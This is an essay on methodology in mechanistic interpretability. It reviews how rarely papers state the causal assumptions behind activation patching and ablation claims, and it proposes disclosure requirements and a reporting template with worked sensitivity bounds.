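Readers can judge a bound only if they know which assumption it concerns, but interpretability papers rarely list their assumptions. Lin and Liu, who named the three assumptions behind activation patching, audited published papers to count how many state the conditions under which their causal claims hold.

### What the audit found

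In the first part of the audit, one coder examined ten prominent papers, chosen to cover circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions informally, and four stated none. Three included a partial sensitivity analysis, but none tested whether its assumptions held.

Lin and Liu mainly object that papers report a validation metric where they should state an assumption. For example, a paper might report how much patching a head changes the logit difference. That number doesn't establish that the patch worked through the pathway the model normally uses, as the dispute over subspace patching in GPT-2 small showed. Five of the ten papers reported a metric in place of an assumption, three partly did, and the two that didn't were about how such metrics can fail.

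In the second part, two people independently coded 30 papers. Both coders marked 19 papers as using a validation metric in place of assumptions, and 26 papers were marked this way by at least one coder.

| What the coders judged | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Tests of assumptions | 77% | 0.52 |
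| Validation metric in place of assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

Cohen's kappa is 0 when coders agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The coders would have agreed on disclosure for about 41% of papers by chance, so 57% agreement is only modestly better than chance.

The disagreements about disclosure all went the same way, however. Neither coder found a dedicated section, so they used only the labels "partial" and "none". Lin and Liu also report a related statistic, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14. With 13 disagreements among 30 papers, the two statistics are consistent only if one coder saw partial disclosure in all 13 and the other saw none. The coders evidently applied different standards. Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, because clear assumptions would have been easy to recognise, but it could equally mean that the coding rule was vague. When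 another person recoded the 30 papers, agreement with the stricter set of labels was even lower, with a kappa of 0.08 on disclosure and 0.25 on substitution.

A more serious problem is that the coders of the 30 papers saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so the count would probably have been zero even if several papers had one. Lin and Liu still treat zero out of 30 as their most secure finding. The evidence that such sections are missing comes almost entirely from the first ten papers, where the coder searched the main text. Ten hand-picked papers can't show how common the omission is, though at least one would probably have had such a section if disclosure were standard.

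Papers also tend to word their claims too strongly. In a pilot study of 185 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 47% to 54% used language that can imply more than the method supports. A typical example is calling some heads "the circuit" when patching has shown only that changing them affects the output. A language model made the initial judgements and treated "may encode" as "encodes", so the true share of overstated claims could be lower. Joshi and colleagues warn against taking the figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

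### Five requirements and three objections

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the strategy for identifying it.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what finding would count against it.
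5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

A confounding bound is a form of sensitivity analysis, so a researcher might offer one to meet the fourth requirement. For an ablation, the bound would meet that requirement only formally, because it wouldn't test whether the ablation had activated a dormant circuit.

One objection is that interpretability is engineering, so its methods only have to work. Lin and Liu reply that the requirements apply only to papers that use causal language, and engineering papers can describe their results without it. But researchers could then avoid the requirements by changing a few verbs. Joshi and colleagues give a better answer to the similar view that researchers should judge methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Success on a test task is informative about other tasks only if the test rules out explanations that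 would pass it and fail elsewhere. An engineer who deploys the method assumes the test has ruled these out, whether or not the paper mentions causes.

Another objection is that formal disclosure is premature in a young field. Lin and Liu respond that they don't impose any particular causal framework or statistical method, and only ask researchers to state the assumptions their interventions already rely on. This seems right, since researchers can state an assumption before they can test it.

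The last objection is that the new sections would become boilerplate. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewer guidance should distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. Economists' experience gives some reason for concern, since most of the papers in Masten and Poirier's survey that reported a delta used only one R-max.

### Choosing the variables comes first

All five requirements assume that the variables in a causal claim are well defined. Researchers have to define them before any formal analysis, and the analysis can't show whether they chose a good definition. Epidemiologists face this problem when they ask whether obesity causes early death. People can lose weight through exercise, surgery or illness, with very different effects on survival, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies how the weight would change.

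A claim that an attention head makes a model truthful is also incomplete until the researcher specifies what to do to the head and which answers count as truthful. A sensitivity analysis can't check these definitions. For example, it would not have revealed that Alam's "unfair" label almost coincided with naming a social group.

Automatic methods still require judgement. When a sparse autoencoder learns features, people choose its training data and objective, and a person or another model has to name the features. The experiments researchers can run also limit what they can distinguish. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

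The practical remedy is to publish a plain-language definition of each variable, along with the labelling procedure and a sample of cases that people have checked. Other researchers could then dispute the definition, which is hard to do from code alone. Zeroing a given head changes the logit for "Mary" by the same amount whatever anyone calls the head, but saying that the head handles names, truth or fairness is a judgement.

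### Separating kinds of evidence

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating claims about circuits, separates problems with definitions from problems with causal evidence. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* asks five questions about a claim:

- Construct validity: is the thing that the claim describes a coherent concept?
- Measurement validity: is the instrument reliable?
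- Internal validity: does the evidence show that the component performs the computation?
- External validity: does the result hold beyond the conditions tested?
- Interpretive validity: does the evidence support the researcher's explanation?

Strong evidence on one question can't compensate for weak evidence on another. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* gives the example of a learned feature that is active mainly on nouns. Without an intervention, the claim that the feature represents nouns stays at the lowest tier, "Proposed", however strong the correlation. An intervention would raise the claim above that tier only if it showed an effect specific to nouns.

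The framework is still unsettled. These two pages rank "Triangulated" and "Mechanistically supported" claims in opposite orders. According to one, no published paper has reached the top tier, but the other places an account of a small transformer trained on modular addition there.

Mechanistic Validity's numerical thresholds also need better support. Its *Internal Validity* page counts a circuit as sufficient if it recovers at least 70% of the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated, but gives no derivation for that figure. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small recovers 87% with mean ablation but less than 50% with some other methods, so whether it passes depends on the replacement value. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that proposes a similar framework, acknowledges that its own thresholds may lack theoretical grounding.

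Mechanistic Validity also uses "confound" differently from economists. To pass its *Criterion I5 — Confound Control*, a researcher must show that an ablation effect doesn't come from collateral damage to other components, mainly by comparing replacement methods. "Controlled for confounds" could mean this or an adjustment for common causes, so a paper that uses the phrase should also name the threat.

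### How often the conclusion changes

Disclosing every setting may still leave readers unsure how much the settings matter. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured their effect on circuits that explain indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The study combined search methods, ablation methods, metrics and other settings from published code in 15,840 ways, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were most important and how many components were involved.

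Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers. The next most common, from 28%, attributed it mainly to late layers.

Differences in circuit size account for much of this disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27%. That is still high for a question as basic as which part of the model matters most. The percentages depend on which settings Mahale included, and one metric supplied 52% of the combinations that produced a circuit because a selection rule discarded most of the others. The study covers only one model and one task.

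Mahale proposes treating circuit evidence as stable enough for regulatory documents only if a large majority of defensible settings lead to the same statement. The most lenient version requires 80% of settings to agree, about twice the share that led to the most common statement. The circuits differ because of the researcher's choices rather than a hidden common cause, so a confounding bound would not capture this instability.

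### A reporting template

Existing templates record which checks a claim has passed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists necessity, sufficiency, comparison with random baselines and stability across random seeds, among others. Mechanistic Validity's *B — How to Write a Verdict Statement* adds the scope of the claim and the experiments that would strengthen it. Neither requires the researcher to say how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion.

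The template below adds that information. No published study seems to use it, but its six entries follow from the methods for bounding errors in regressions and ablations:

- Estimand: the exact effect, including the outcome measure and the inputs it covers.
- Intervention distribution: which components the researcher changes, in what combinations and to what values. A correlational study should describe the intervention whose result it is trying to predict.
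- Kind of evidence: recorded activations, a gradient-based score or an actual intervention.
- Threat: the particular error that the bound covers, such as a hidden common cause, an unsuitable replacement value or an interaction between components.
- Parameter and justification: the quantity the researcher has to assume, and the reason for believing it is within the stated limit.
- Value at which the conclusion changes: how large the parameter must be to overturn the claim. With delta, this should include the value that reverses the effect's sign.

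The table fills in the template for a correlational claim and an ablation claim. The correlational claim uses the invented regression from earlier, in which the logit difference rises by 0.50 per unit of a head's activity. The ablation claim uses the published results for five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed important for GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| | Correlational claim | Ablation claim |
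|---|---|---|
| Claim | The head's activity raises Mary's logit relative to John's | The five heads contribute more to performance on GSM8K than random heads do |
| Estimand | Average change in logit difference per unit of activity, over the sentences in the study | Fall in GSM8K performance from ablating the five heads, minus the fall from ablating five random heads |
| Intervention distribution | None carried out; the coefficient predicts the result of raising the head's activity by one unit on the same sentences | All five heads together, replaced with their averages |
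| Kind of evidence | Regression on recorded activations, with other heads as controls | Intervention |
| Threat | A property of the sentence that affects both the head and the output | Damage that replacing any five heads with averages would cause |
| Parameter and justification | Strength of the hidden property compared with the strongest measured head; no good reason to set a limit | Damage from replacing random heads with averages; assumed to be about 6%, the figure for replacing them with zeros |
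| Value at which the conclusion changes | 1.6 times the strongest measured head | 36.3%, about six times the assumed damage |

The 1.6 comes from the partial R-squared formula. Suppose a hidden variable as strong as the strongest measured head would explain 12% of the leftover variation in the head's activity and 30% of that in the logit difference. With a standard error of 0.05 and 900 degrees of freedom, the bias could be as large as

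0.05 × √(900 × 0.30 × 0.12 / 0.88) ≈ 0.30

and the coefficient would fall from 0.50 to 0.20. If both shares were 1.6 times as large, at about 19% and 47%, the bias would remove the whole effect. A hidden property that strong is quite plausible in a network, so the researcher should report an association, or ablate the head and replace this entry with an experimental one.

The ablation claim is much more secure, because it would fail only if replacing random heads with their averages were about six times as damaging as replacing them with zeros. The researcher could remove the need for this assumption by running that control. Other threats would need their own entries. For example, self-repair could make 36.3% an underestimate of what the five heads normally contribute. And if the heads help the model follow any long problem, ablating them would lower its GSM8K score even if they do nothing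 specific to mathematics.
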